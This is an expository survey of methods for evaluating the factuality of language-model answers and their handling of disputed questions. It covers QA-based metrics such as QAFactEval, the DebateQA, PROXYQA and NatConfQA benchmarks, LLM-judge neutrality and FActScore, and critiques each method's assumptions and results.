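In the paper's toy example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but the Bucks in the summary. From the phrase "the Bucks", the model generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?". The answer from the summary is "the Bucks", so the question passes the filter. The answer from the source is "the Rockets", and the match between the two team names scores 0.20.

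The paper's example stops there, but the summary has another noun phrase, "the Knicks". Its question would be something like "Who beat the Bucks?", which the source can't answer. If the question-answering model marks the question as unanswerable, the phrase scores 0 and the summary averages 0.10. If the model returns the most likely name in the source, "the Knicks", the phrase scores 1 and the average rises to 0.60. The verdict on the whole summary can therefore depend on whether the model marks one question as unanswerable.

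### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component at a time to see how much it matters. Fabbri and colleagues ran theirs on validation data from SummaC, a benchmark that combines six datasets of summaries that people have judged for consistency.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full QAFactEval | 77.5 |
| Questions about named entities only | 66.4 |
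| Questions from a smaller T5 model | 67.0 |
| Other question-answering models | 75.7 to 77.4 |
| Answers must match exactly | 68.4 |
| Answers compared by F1 | 71.7 |
| Score only whether the source can answer | 73.3 |
| No filtering of questions | 73.8 |
| No zero for unanswerable questions | 72.1 |
| Neither filtering nor zeros | 67.4 |

Generating questions only about names of people, places and the like makes the evaluation worse because most statements go unchecked. A summary contains about three such names on average, while the other selection methods yield more than ten phrases.

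The wording of the questions matters almost as much. The best question generator copied most of its words from the summary and wrote longer questions, averaging about 17 tokens compared with about 10 for the others. In one example, the summary said that Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England football squad. The best generator produced the clumsy question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", which drew the right answer, "Townsend's call-up", from the source. A more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", which drew the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad" and a match of only 0.30.

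The choice of question-answering model hardly matters as long as the judgement of which questions have answers stays the same, as it did in these tests. Wang and colleagues found something similar. QAGS reached a correlation of 0.51 using their strongest question-answering model, which scored 84 on a standard test, and 0.55 using a weaker one, which scored 76.

The pipeline mainly fails when it generates a bad question or misjudges whether a question has an answer. Scoring unanswerable questions as zero helps because a question-answering model forced to answer will often pick a phrase that appears in the source in another context, and the comparison then counts a false statement as correct. But this rule can also penalize a true statement. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would perform two shows, and the summary included the sentence "The band will perform two shows." The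 model wrongly classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the question scored 0. If forced to answer, the model would have given "Twisted Sister", with a match score of 0.80.

On the SummaC test data, QAFactEval averaged 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric. That entailment metric was a single model trained on general pairs of sentences, so generating and answering questions gained about two points over a much simpler method. QAFactEval also scored lower than at least one entailment metric on three of the six datasets. Combining it with an entailment metric raised the average to 79.5% when the researchers tuned the combination on human verdicts from each dataset, and to 78.3% when they did not.

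### Finding the false phrase

In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on summaries in which people had marked the false words. Both methods were worse at locating these words than a trivial rule that marks a word as false if it doesn't occur in the source, even though a method that scores each phrase separately ought to be able to locate errors. Wang and colleagues had presented this ability as an advantage of QAGS.

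The main cause, as in the Knicks example, is that a question about a true phrase contains the rest of the sentence, including any false part. In one of their cases, a summary correctly said that someone collected matchbox labels but invented a duration of 15 years. The question about the labels was "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source mentions nothing that lasted 15 years, so a good question-answering model should label the question unanswerable, and the metric then marks "matchbox labels" as the error.

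Questions generated from an inaccurate answer often contain its invented details. In one set of inaccurate BBC summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained an invented detail, compared with 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 93% of true phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65% when it contained an invented detail.

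Shorter questions repeat fewer of the errors in the text being checked, but they can have several correct answers. For a summary about heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" might get the answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from an article that mentions all three counties. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of various lengths for 150 summaries, and no length located errors better than QAFactEval's own questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase in hindsight helped, but this requires already knowing where the errors are.

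They conclude that designers should prefer entailment. A long question contains nearly everything in the sentence it was generated from, so deciding whether the source can answer it is nearly the same as deciding whether the source supports the sentence. The ablations support this: QAFactEval still reached 73.3% accuracy when it ignored what the answers were and scored only whether the source contained one.

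Inherited errors affect the verdict on a whole summary less, because they occur only in summaries that already contain an error. But a chatbot developer usually wants to know which sentence of a long answer to fix.

### From summaries to long answers

Unlike a summary, a long answer often comes without a source to check it against, so someone has to find documents that cover everything the answer says, or the evaluator has to search for them. If the documents about road salt never mention food, the true claim that salt seasons food scores 0. That score correctly measures faithfulness to those documents, but it doesn't mean the claim is false. When a system has looked up documents before answering, the evaluator can use those, but they may be wrong.

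Errors also accumulate over the stages. If four stages each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, all four would work for only 81% of questions. Wang and colleagues checked 400 generated questions and their answers by hand. Nearly 9% of the questions made no sense, and the model answered 32.5% wrongly from the article, compared with under 2% from the much shorter summary. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but worded so differently that F1 did not count them as a match. When Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions, 94% were sound, but the question-answering model answered only 78% correctly. It made more mistakes on long articles, so the method may also be less reliable for answers that draw on many documents.

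Averaging over more questions removes some of this noise. QAGS's correlation with human judgement on CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. But averaging also reduces the effect of each real error on the score. In an answer with 100 noun phrases, one false phrase might lower the score by only 0.01, and two mistakes by the question-answering model would lower it more.

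Some errors fall outside noun phrases. Kamoi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the false words in their summaries were outside the phrases that these metrics check. If the road-salt answer said that salt *raises* the freezing point of water, a generator might produce "What does salt raise?", which contains the word that needs checking. An accurate model would find no answer in the source, but a less accurate one would reply "the freezing point of water", and the false claim would get full marks.

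Like any measure of precision, this method also fails to detect omissions. QuestEval's recall half would penalize an answer for leaving things out, but not necessarily the things it should have included. A summary should cover whatever matters in the article, whereas what belongs in an answer depends on the user's question. For example, a handbook on winter road maintenance contains a great deal that someone asking why people salt roads doesn't need.

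Min and colleagues considered generated questions when they built FActScore, which checks short claims one at a time. In one version, a language model turned each claim into a question with an expected answer, answered the question separately, and compared the two answers. In the other, the model received the claim and simply had to say whether it was true or false. With passages from Wikipedia to consult, the true-or-false version agreed much better with human verdicts, with F1 scores of 79, 71 and 69 on the output of three subject models, compared with 65, 58 and 47 for the question version. (F1 here combines precision and recall of the verdicts, not of words.)

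The generated questions were often too vague. From the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", with "Architect" as the expected answer, but the answer given was "Vice President". Both answers were correct, but they didn't match, so the evaluator rejected the claim. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably write better questions. But the trade-off that Kamoi and colleagues describe would remain, because short questions can have several right answers and long ones can repeat errors from the text being checked.

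### Prepared questions: PROXYQA

*PROXYQA* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles of the two texts. Experts write the test questions in advance, and the evaluator must answer them from the long text alone. The benchmark has 100 broad questions that call for a report, such as one about ways to split the training of a large language model across many computers. For each, the experts decided what a good report must cover and wrote test questions in the form of short statements, an average of about 15.5 per broad question. GPT-4 reads the tested model's report and marks each statement as true, false or not mentioned. The score is the share of statements on which GPT-4's marks match the experts'.

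For road salt, the prepared statements might be "Ice makes roads slippery" (true), "Salt lowers the freezing point of water" (true) and "Salt works in the coldest weather" (false). The evaluator gets the first one wrong because the example answer doesn't mention slipperiness. It gets the second one right. It marks the third as true, disagreeing with the experts, because the answer says salt works at any temperature. The score is therefore 1/3, and the seasoning claim doesn't affect it.

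| Method | Who or what supplies the questions | Text that must answer them | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, FEQA, QAFactEval | a model, from the text under test | the source | unsupported statements |
| QuestEval, recall half | a model, from the source | the text under test | content missing from the text |
| PROXYQA | experts, in advance | the text under test | expected points that are missing or wrong |

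PROXYQA therefore measures something close to factual recall, and it needs no source documents at scoring time. But the statements and their approved verdicts are effectively reference material, and people had to prepare them for each question. More than half of the questions concern subjects that change over time, so the experts have to keep updating them.

An invented detail lowers a report's score only if it contradicts a prepared statement, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure hallucination. A longer report therefore has more chances to gain points and little risk of losing them. They argue that length doesn't decide the result, because the base version of LLaMA2-13B wrote the longest reports, at about 1,900 words, and scored 4%. But among the other eight systems whose lengths they list, the two that wrote the most, New Bing and GPT-4-Turbo, also scored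 highest, at 39% and 34%. The systems date from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest only.

In a manual check of 100 statements, GPT-4's verdicts were correct and based on the report 91% of the time. Tan and colleagues also compared reports from New Bing and GPT-4-Turbo on ten questions. PROXYQA's choices agreed with the majority of five human judges 63% of the time, while GPT models that graded the reports directly agreed at most 48% of the time and tended to favour GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison suggests that a judge with specific points to look for is less prone to bias than one with a general scale, though ten questions are too few to establish much.

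### What has replaced these pipelines

By 2024, checking each sentence directly against the source had overtaken QAFactEval. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that does this and compared it with older metrics on ten datasets, most of them containing text from language models. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences supported a fact only when taken together. Removing one of those sentences produced a similar document that no longer supported the fact, so the model had to learn to combine sentences.

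| Checker | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost of checking about 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | $1.87 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |

QAFactEval also scored lower than AlignScore, an older specialized checker that reached 70.4%. However, QAFactEval did considerably better on long-form answers than its average suggests. The comparison used one fixed cut-off for each metric, whereas the SummaC tests tuned the cut-off to each dataset, but *MiniCheck* reports similar results with tuning.

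To check a sentence against a document, GPT-4 needed only a prompt containing both. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and an evaluator can now give one a long document and ask directly which statements the document doesn't support. A stronger model would also improve a question pipeline, but the pipeline would still have to phrase each question well.

In 2026, SCORE and the package ragR still use generated questions, but to measure relevance, which doesn't require a source to supply the answers. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues study takes an approach similar to PROXYQA's, except that language models instead of experts write the list of required points. This removes most of the expert labour but leaves open whether the points are the right ones.

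## Judging answers to disputed questions

A handbook for road crews can show that the claim "road salt works at any temperature" is false, but it can't settle whether towns should salt their roads in winter. Salt prevents crashes, but it also washes into rivers and corrodes bridges. An answer that listed only the benefits or only the harms could have a factual precision of 1, because good sources support every claim in it, but it would give the reader a poor picture of the question.

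Good sources can also contradict each other about facts. If one study finds an effect and another finds none, an evaluator that reads only one of them will reach a verdict that depends on which one it read. An evaluator that reads both and accepts any claim that either supports will accept both that the effect exists and that it doesn't. FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a claim isn't open to debate, which is safe for a date of birth but not for questions on which sources disagree.

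DebateQA (Xu et al.) scores whether an answer covers several points of view and whether it tells the reader that the question is disputed.

### Choosing the questions

About half of DebateQA's candidate questions came from an earlier dataset, *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), which drew on questions posted on Quora. GPT-3.5 gave each question a provisional controversy score, and the researchers picked 29,201 questions, mostly high-scoring ones, for human annotators. Up to five people rated how likely each question was to provoke strong emotion and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions about it. The 2,281 questions that averaged at least 4 on both ratings counted as controversial. "Does God exist?" is their example of a controversial question. People also disagree about "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?", but they don't get upset about it, so it isn't controversial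 in this sense.

The annotators often disagreed about what was controversial. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was only 0.35 for both ratings. The researchers asked about the general public in the "Western world", and the source questions date from 2017 or earlier, so the list is limited to one public and one period. The emotional requirement also excludes disputes that specialists conduct calmly.

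Xu and colleagues added 434 questions from ConflictingQA, a dataset of questions on which web pages disagree, and 1,758 from nine websites, mostly lists of debate topics. Removing duplicates left 3,216 questions.

### Collecting the points of view

GPT-4 turned each question into search queries, and a program kept the three to five most relevant pages from web addresses ending in .edu, .gov, .org, .info or .pro. GPT-4 then read these pages and stated each point of view it found in a short sentence. It expanded each sentence into an explanation of up to 300 words, using only the pages that the point of view came from. The sentence and its explanation together make one partial answer.

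The researchers dropped questions with fewer than three suitable pages or fewer than three points of view, leaving a final set of 2,941. Three annotators checked whether the pages supported each partial answer and whether it addressed the question from a particular perspective. These checks left 10,873 partial answers, about 3.7 per question. The dataset first appeared in 2024, and the paper was published in conference proceedings in March 2026.

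One of the questions is "Does birth order influence personality traits?" Its first partial answer says that birth order has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits. The second says that firstborns score higher on intelligence. The third says that birth order has no effect on extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness, which are four of the Big Five. The researchers had checked for duplicates, but the first and third express nearly the same view, so an answer that takes this view gets credit for it twice.

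### Perspective Diversity

The first metric, Perspective Diversity, uses perplexity to estimate how much of the partial answers' content an answer contains. A small evaluator model reads the subject model's answer $A$, followed by the instruction "Please restate." The metric then calculates how predictable each partial answer $PA_i$ would be as the evaluator's reply. The published formula adds up the results:

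$$\text{P.D.} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(PA_i \mid A, \text{"Please restate."})$$

Lower is better. Suppose a partial answer had only four tokens, and after reading $A$ the evaluator gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity would be

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25\right)\right) = 64^{1/4} \approx 2.83$$

However, the reported scores can't be sums, and are probably averages over the partial answers. Perplexity is never below 1, so a sum over 3.7 partial answers would average at least 3.7, but GPT-4o's score is 3.07 and some scores are close to 2. This affects how large the differences between models look. Xu and colleagues estimate that the weakest model they tested, Qwen2 0.5B, was about three to nine times worse than GPT-4o at conveying the partial answers. Their conversion assumes a sum and uses an approximation that works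 only for smaller numbers than these. If the scores are averages, it is simpler to divide Qwen2 0.5B's score by GPT-4o's, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers made each token of the partial answers roughly 2.1 to 2.7 times as probable as Qwen2 0.5B's did.

An average also can't show whether an answer is balanced. If three partial answers have perplexities of 2, 2 and 8 given a long answer, the long answer has probably neglected the third view. Its average is still 4, the same as if all three had a perplexity of 4.

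The metric also depends heavily on examples and details, which make up most of the tokens in a partial answer. The point of view is one sentence, while the explanation can be 300 words long. An answer that mentions the same examples as the partial answer will score better than one that expresses the same views with different examples. A small evaluator might also assign a fairly high probability to "birth order affects personality" after reading that it doesn't, because the two statements share most of their words.

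### How well the metric matches human rankings

To test the metric, Xu and colleagues had five models answer 100 of the questions. Three annotators compared every pair of answers to each question, and the researchers converted these choices into rankings. The table gives the Spearman correlation of several scoring methods with the human rankings. G-Eval prompts an LLM judge to follow a list of evaluation steps before grading.

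| Scoring method | Model doing the scoring | Correlation with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective Diversity | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | 0.825 |
| Perspective Diversity | Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion) | 0.733 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4o | 0.706 |
| Single grade from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | 0.692 |
| BLEU, against the partial answers | none | 0.667 |
| Number of viewpoints | GPT-4o | 0.398 |
| G-Eval | Phi-3 mini | −0.003 |

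The best result is close to the correlation between the annotators, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. GPT-2 did better than GPT-4o, even though it is much older. The partial answers probably explain much of this, because GPT-2, a small model, only had to compare texts, whereas GPT-4o had to judge each answer without the partial answers. Even BLEU, when given the partial answers to compare with, came close to GPT-4o.

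But the correlation of 0.825 doesn't show that the metric measures diversity. The annotators' instructions also asked for specific, credible evidence and a clear statement that the question was controversial, and GPT-4o's counts of viewpoints matched the annotators' rankings poorly. The five models ranged from GPT-4o to a version of Qwen1.5 with 4 billion parameters, and ranking models this different is easier than ranking close competitors. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, answer length.

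### Scores and answer length

The main experiment tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 questions, with a prompt that didn't mention that the questions were disputed. These models are now old, but their results are a useful test of the metric. The table uses Qwen2 0.5B as the evaluator for Perspective Diversity. The last column gives the share of answers that passed the second metric, Dispute Awareness, with Phi-3 medium as the judge.

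| Model | Average length (tokens) | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Dispute Awareness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 94.5 |
| Phi-3 small | 412 | 3.50 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 381 | 3.51 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 255 | 4.18 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 | 93.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 218 | 4.82 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 85.6 |
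| Qwen2 1.5B | 169 | 5.60 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79.2 |

Ranking the models by Perspective Diversity gives almost the same order as ranking them by answer length. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.97, or 0.96 with GPT-2 as the evaluator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most capable models of 2024, but it wrote short answers and ranked eighth, behind the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

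Xu and colleagues tested the effect of answer length in an appendix. They told six models roughly how many tokens to write and plotted the scores against the actual lengths of the answers. Longer answers generally scored better, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed at equal lengths. They conclude that the three models have comparable knowledge and that GPT-4o benefits because it tends to write more.

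The researchers attribute the effect of length to longer answers containing more information. That is probably partly true, since presenting four views takes more words than presenting one. But a longer answer also gives the evaluator more words and names from which to predict the partial answers, even if it adds no new view. Padding answers without adding viewpoints would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers report no such test. Other metrics also favour long answers, though few rankings follow length this closely.

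The prompt also had a large effect on scores. On 200 of the questions, asking for as comprehensive an answer as possible improved GPT-4o mini's score from 3.91 to 2.13. A more detailed prompt, which asked for evidence and opposing views, improved Phi-3 mini's from 4.71 to 2.88. That is better than the 3.07 GPT-4o scored with the plain prompt in the main experiment, although the questions were not exactly the same. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how much a model writes, and how many sides it presents, when the prompt doesn't ask for either. This may be useful to a developer, but it's different from measuring how well the model understands a dispute.

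### Dispute Awareness

Dispute Awareness measures whether an answer says outright that the matter is in dispute. An LLM judge reads the question, the answer and five worked examples, then replies with 1 if the answer does so and 0 otherwise. The answer "Salting roads saves lives but pollutes rivers" might score 0, because it mentions both sides without saying that people disagree.

Sun and colleagues had used a much cruder test for whether an answer acknowledged the dispute. They counted the phrase "As an AI language model", because models often began such answers with it. On answers from the newer models in DebateQA's validation test, this method was right only 22% of the time.

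The best judge for Dispute Awareness, Phi-3 medium, had an accuracy of 80% on 500 answers that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that about 76% of these answers acknowledged the dispute, so Phi-3 medium was only slightly more accurate than a judge that always replied "1". Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance. For a yes-or-no verdict, it equals the area under the ROC curve, which the researchers report. It was 73% for Phi-3 medium and 53% for Qwen2 1.5B, the second judge in the main experiment, where guessing would give 50%.

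Xu and colleagues' figures imply that Phi-3 medium wrongly passed around four in ten of the answers that didn't acknowledge a dispute. They say that models "excel in recognizing debate" because even the weakest model's answers passed more than 70% of the time, but a model that seldom acknowledged disputes could also get a respectable score. For the same reason, small differences between models in the last column of the table mean little.

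### False balance and refusals

A model could score higher on both metrics by presenting a settled question as open. DebateQA includes the question "How do crop circles form?", and the researchers' diagram of their method lists creation by extraterrestrials as one point of view. If such a view is among the partial answers, including it improves an answer's score. Xu and colleagues warn that a user might take a wide range of views on climate change as a sign that all of them are equally valid, and that developers could use Dispute Awareness to build models that treat settled facts as debatable.

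They also considered a metric that would have required an equally positive or negative tone towards each view, and rejected it. One side of a dispute often dominates in mainstream society, they argue, and a model should reflect this and not balance the views artificially. This is a reasonable position, but their metrics don't implement it. Perspective Diversity gives a fringe view the same weight as a widely held one. Another appendix introduces a Directional Bias Index, which measures how similar an answer is to each partial answer, converts the similarities into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and calculates how concentrated they are across the $K$ partial answers:

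$$\text{DBI} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i^2 - \frac{1}{K}}{1 - \frac{1}{K}}$$

Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.19, and equal weights would give 0. The researchers treat lower values as better because they indicate more even coverage, but this is close to the artificial balance they had argued against.

Another way to discourage baseless views is to count them against the answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures that compare an answer's views with the set of views that people hold or consider defensible. Coverage, which corresponds to recall, is the share of this set that the answer includes. Validity, which corresponds to precision, is the share of the answer's views that belong to the set. If people hold four views about road salt, and an answer presents three of them along with three that nobody supports, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity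 is 1/2. Perspective Diversity resembles only coverage, so an evaluator that uses it needs a separate check for invented or indefensible views.

Refusals are also hard to score. A model that replies "This is a controversial topic, so I would rather not comment" might pass the Dispute Awareness test but would score badly on Perspective Diversity. Xu and colleagues observed that models with strong safety training often declined questions about subjects like Donald Trump. They would prefer models to give a balanced overview, but they say evaluators shouldn't treat a refusal only as a failure, since it may be a deliberate safeguard. Sun and colleagues likewise say that refusing may be better for the system's developer than giving a biased answer, but that the user learns nothing. Reporting the refusal rate separately would make low scores easier to interpret.

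### Whose views count

The choice of web domains favours established institutions. Xu and colleagues concede that the dataset may underrepresent marginalized, non-Western and dissenting views, but argue that without the filter it could have included misinformation. They add that human annotation ensured that the views were diverse and covered the main strands of each debate. This reply is weak because, in both annotation tasks they describe, annotators work on one partial answer at a time and aren't asked whether an important view is missing. The filter also doesn't guarantee quality, since anyone can register a .org, .info or .pro address.

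Another check for omissions used GPT-4o to read six models' answers to 100 questions and flag those with an important, valid view that the partial answers lacked. It flagged between 3% and 9% of each model's answers. This check can find only views that some model mentioned, so a view that is rare both on institutional websites and in the models' answers would go unnoticed.

The same filter makes it harder to interpret an experiment in which models searched the web before answering. Limiting their search to the chosen domains improved the scores of all five models tested, for example from 3.92 to 3.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the sources. But GPT-4 wrote the partial answers from pages on the same domains, so the models may have found some of those pages.

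Some newer benchmarks take the viewpoints from people instead. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. OvertonBench, whose name refers to the range of views a society considers acceptable (the Overton window), bases its measure of coverage on human judgements. PluralEval extracts opinions from public discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), OvertonBench scores have a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. Answers that sound neutral therefore don't necessarily represent more people's views.

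A benchmark built from people's opinions still needs a good way to score answers. OP-Bench has 60 questions and groups the opinions that users wrote in response to each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OP-Bench's scoring often favours an answer that takes one stance over an answer that presents several. The researchers had a reason to object to this, because they had trained some of their models to present several views. They added results with a modified scoring prompt.

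### Identifying what is in dispute

An answer can say that a question is controversial without identifying what people disagree about. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) introduces NatConfQA, a dataset for testing whether answers identify the disagreement. Annotators wrote questions and answers from fact-checking datasets on climate and health in which some evidence supported a claim and other evidence contradicted it. They then marked which pairs of answers conflicted. For example, 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C conflict as answers to how much warming greenhouse gases cause, while "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" are compatible answers to which pets can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 677 questions, 269 have conflicting answers.

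The subject model receives the question and an average of 5.6 passages. An evaluator model then splits the subject model's response into separate answers and identifies the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. Conflict recall is the share of the marked conflicts that the response conveys, and conflict precision is the share of the response's reported conflicts that exist in the passages.

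With an ordinary prompt, the eight models tested had a conflict precision of at least 80%, but their recall ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 68% for OpenAI's o3. They rarely invented conflicts but often failed to mention real ones. GPT-4o's recall was far below the 95% it scored for Dispute Awareness. The two tests use different questions, and NatConfQA's passages contain the conflict, but much of the gap is probably because a general remark such as "this is a complex issue" can pass DebateQA's test but not NatConfQA's.

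Telling the models to look for conflicts raised recall by 8 to 28 percentage points. It helped least when only some of a question's answers conflicted, with average recall rising from 46% to 53%. For yes-or-no questions, it rose from 55% to 71%. Half of the 160 responses reviewed by hand contained an error. In 42% of the errors, the model gave only one of the conflicting answers. In another 17%, it merged them into a vaguer statement or an average, and in 13% it made up information to reconcile them. A claim-by-claim check would catch the invented information but would usually accept the single answer, since one of the passages supports it.

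NatConfQA gives developers more actionable results than DebateQA because it evaluates particular statements. But annotators must first list the answers and conflicts for every question, and the benchmark covers disagreements about evidence, not values. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

### LLM judges take sides

An LLM judge asked to choose the better answer doesn't need prepared viewpoints, but it may favour one side of the dispute. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, such as "Are there parallel universes?". Where data on human opinions existed, they mostly chose questions on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer.

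In one role, the model answered the question directly and could reply that the matter was debatable. In others, it judged two texts of up to 100 words, one arguing for each side, either by choosing between them or by grading each separately. Equal grades counted as a tie. The models also judged three-round debates between two copies of a model.

On controversial questions, models were far less neutral when judging answers than when answering. Compared with their own answers, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they chose between two answers, 46 to 68 points lower when they graded single answers, and 35 to 75 points lower after debates. So a model that calls a question debatable when a user asks it will usually still pick a winner when it compares two answers to it.

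This doesn't prove that the judges had opinions of their own. They were prompted to consider qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and one text may have argued better. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave both very low scores, which suggests that it was grading the writing. Radharapu and colleagues also found that changing the models in a debate hardly affected how often a judge declared a tie, and they infer that a judge's stance is inherent. But the rate of ties doesn't show which side the judge chose when it picked a winner.

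The models' own answers were highly neutral, but this also depended on the prompt. In an early test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side when answering too. The judges never saw a balanced answer next to a one-sided one, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred the balanced one. Radharapu and colleagues add that neutrality isn't always the right goal. For example, drinking laws differ between countries, and a developer may want the model to give the answer that applies where the user lives.

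## FActScore: the share of claims a knowledge source supports

In FActScore, Min and colleagues split an answer into claims and report the share that a knowledge source supports. The method suits biographies because most claims in them are easier to settle than a question like whether birth order shapes personality.

Splitting an answer into claims gives credit for partial accuracy. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the study, sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. An evaluator judging whole sentences must call such a sentence right or wrong, or use a "partly right" label, which people tend to apply inconsistently. The paper opens with two biographies that both contain errors. Requiring every statement to be correct would give both a score of 0, but FActScore gives one 66.7% and the other 10%.

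### The definition and its assumptions

Let $\mathcal{A}_y$ be the list of claims in an answer $y$, and $\mathcal{C}$ the knowledge source. The score of one answer, and then of a subject model $\mathcal{M}$, is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{I}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a], \qquad \text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

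The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the answer's factual precision. The second formula averages this over the prompts $x$ that the model answered. Suppose a model writes about two people and refuses to write about a third. The source supports 9 of its 10 claims about the first person and 20 of its 40 claims about the second. Its FActScore is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7, whereas pooling all 50 claims would give 0.58. The refusal doesn't lower the score, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims per answer.

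The definition rests on three assumptions:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The statements in the source don't conflict or overlap with each other.

Calling a claim "supported" is deliberately weaker than calling it "true". Min and colleagues argue that claims should be checked against a source that the text's users trust, and that this source can vary by subject. For recent events, it could be a collection of news articles.

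FActScore evaluates biographies because they mostly contain specific, objective statements and because their subjects vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. It uses Wikipedia as the knowledge source because Wikipedia covers people well and rarely contradicts itself.

### The human study

The researchers used Wikidata, a database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, to pick 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They sampled evenly from 20 groups, one for each combination of five levels of fame and four regions of the world. Obscure people therefore count for much more in the results than they would in ordinary chatbot use.

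Three systems received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. They were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. InstructGPT first split the answers into claims, and annotators corrected the results, dividing 18% of the claims further and merging 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then searched English Wikipedia and labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per answer. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

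| System | FActScore (%) | Claims per answer | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Refused to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

All three systems are now outdated, but their error patterns are still informative. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, even though it used web search.

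Precision was lower for claims that came later in an answer. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to start with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to further ones. Tests with short answers would miss both effects.

PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% is low for a system that could look up the right page. Of 30 unsupported claims the researchers examined, a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a name, number or similar detail. For example, PerplexityAI described the baseball player Eric Hacker as "Pitcher of the Year", but Wikipedia lists him as pitcher of the week. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, because 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

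### How well the assumptions hold

Even biographies contain some debatable claims. About 70% of disagreements between two fact-checkers arose because Wikipedia's support for the claim was open to interpretation. One example is the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page calls him one, but Alexander Graham Bell had made a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. The fact-checkers agreed on about 91% of claims overall, so such cases are uncommon in biographies, though they would be more common in answers about history or politics.

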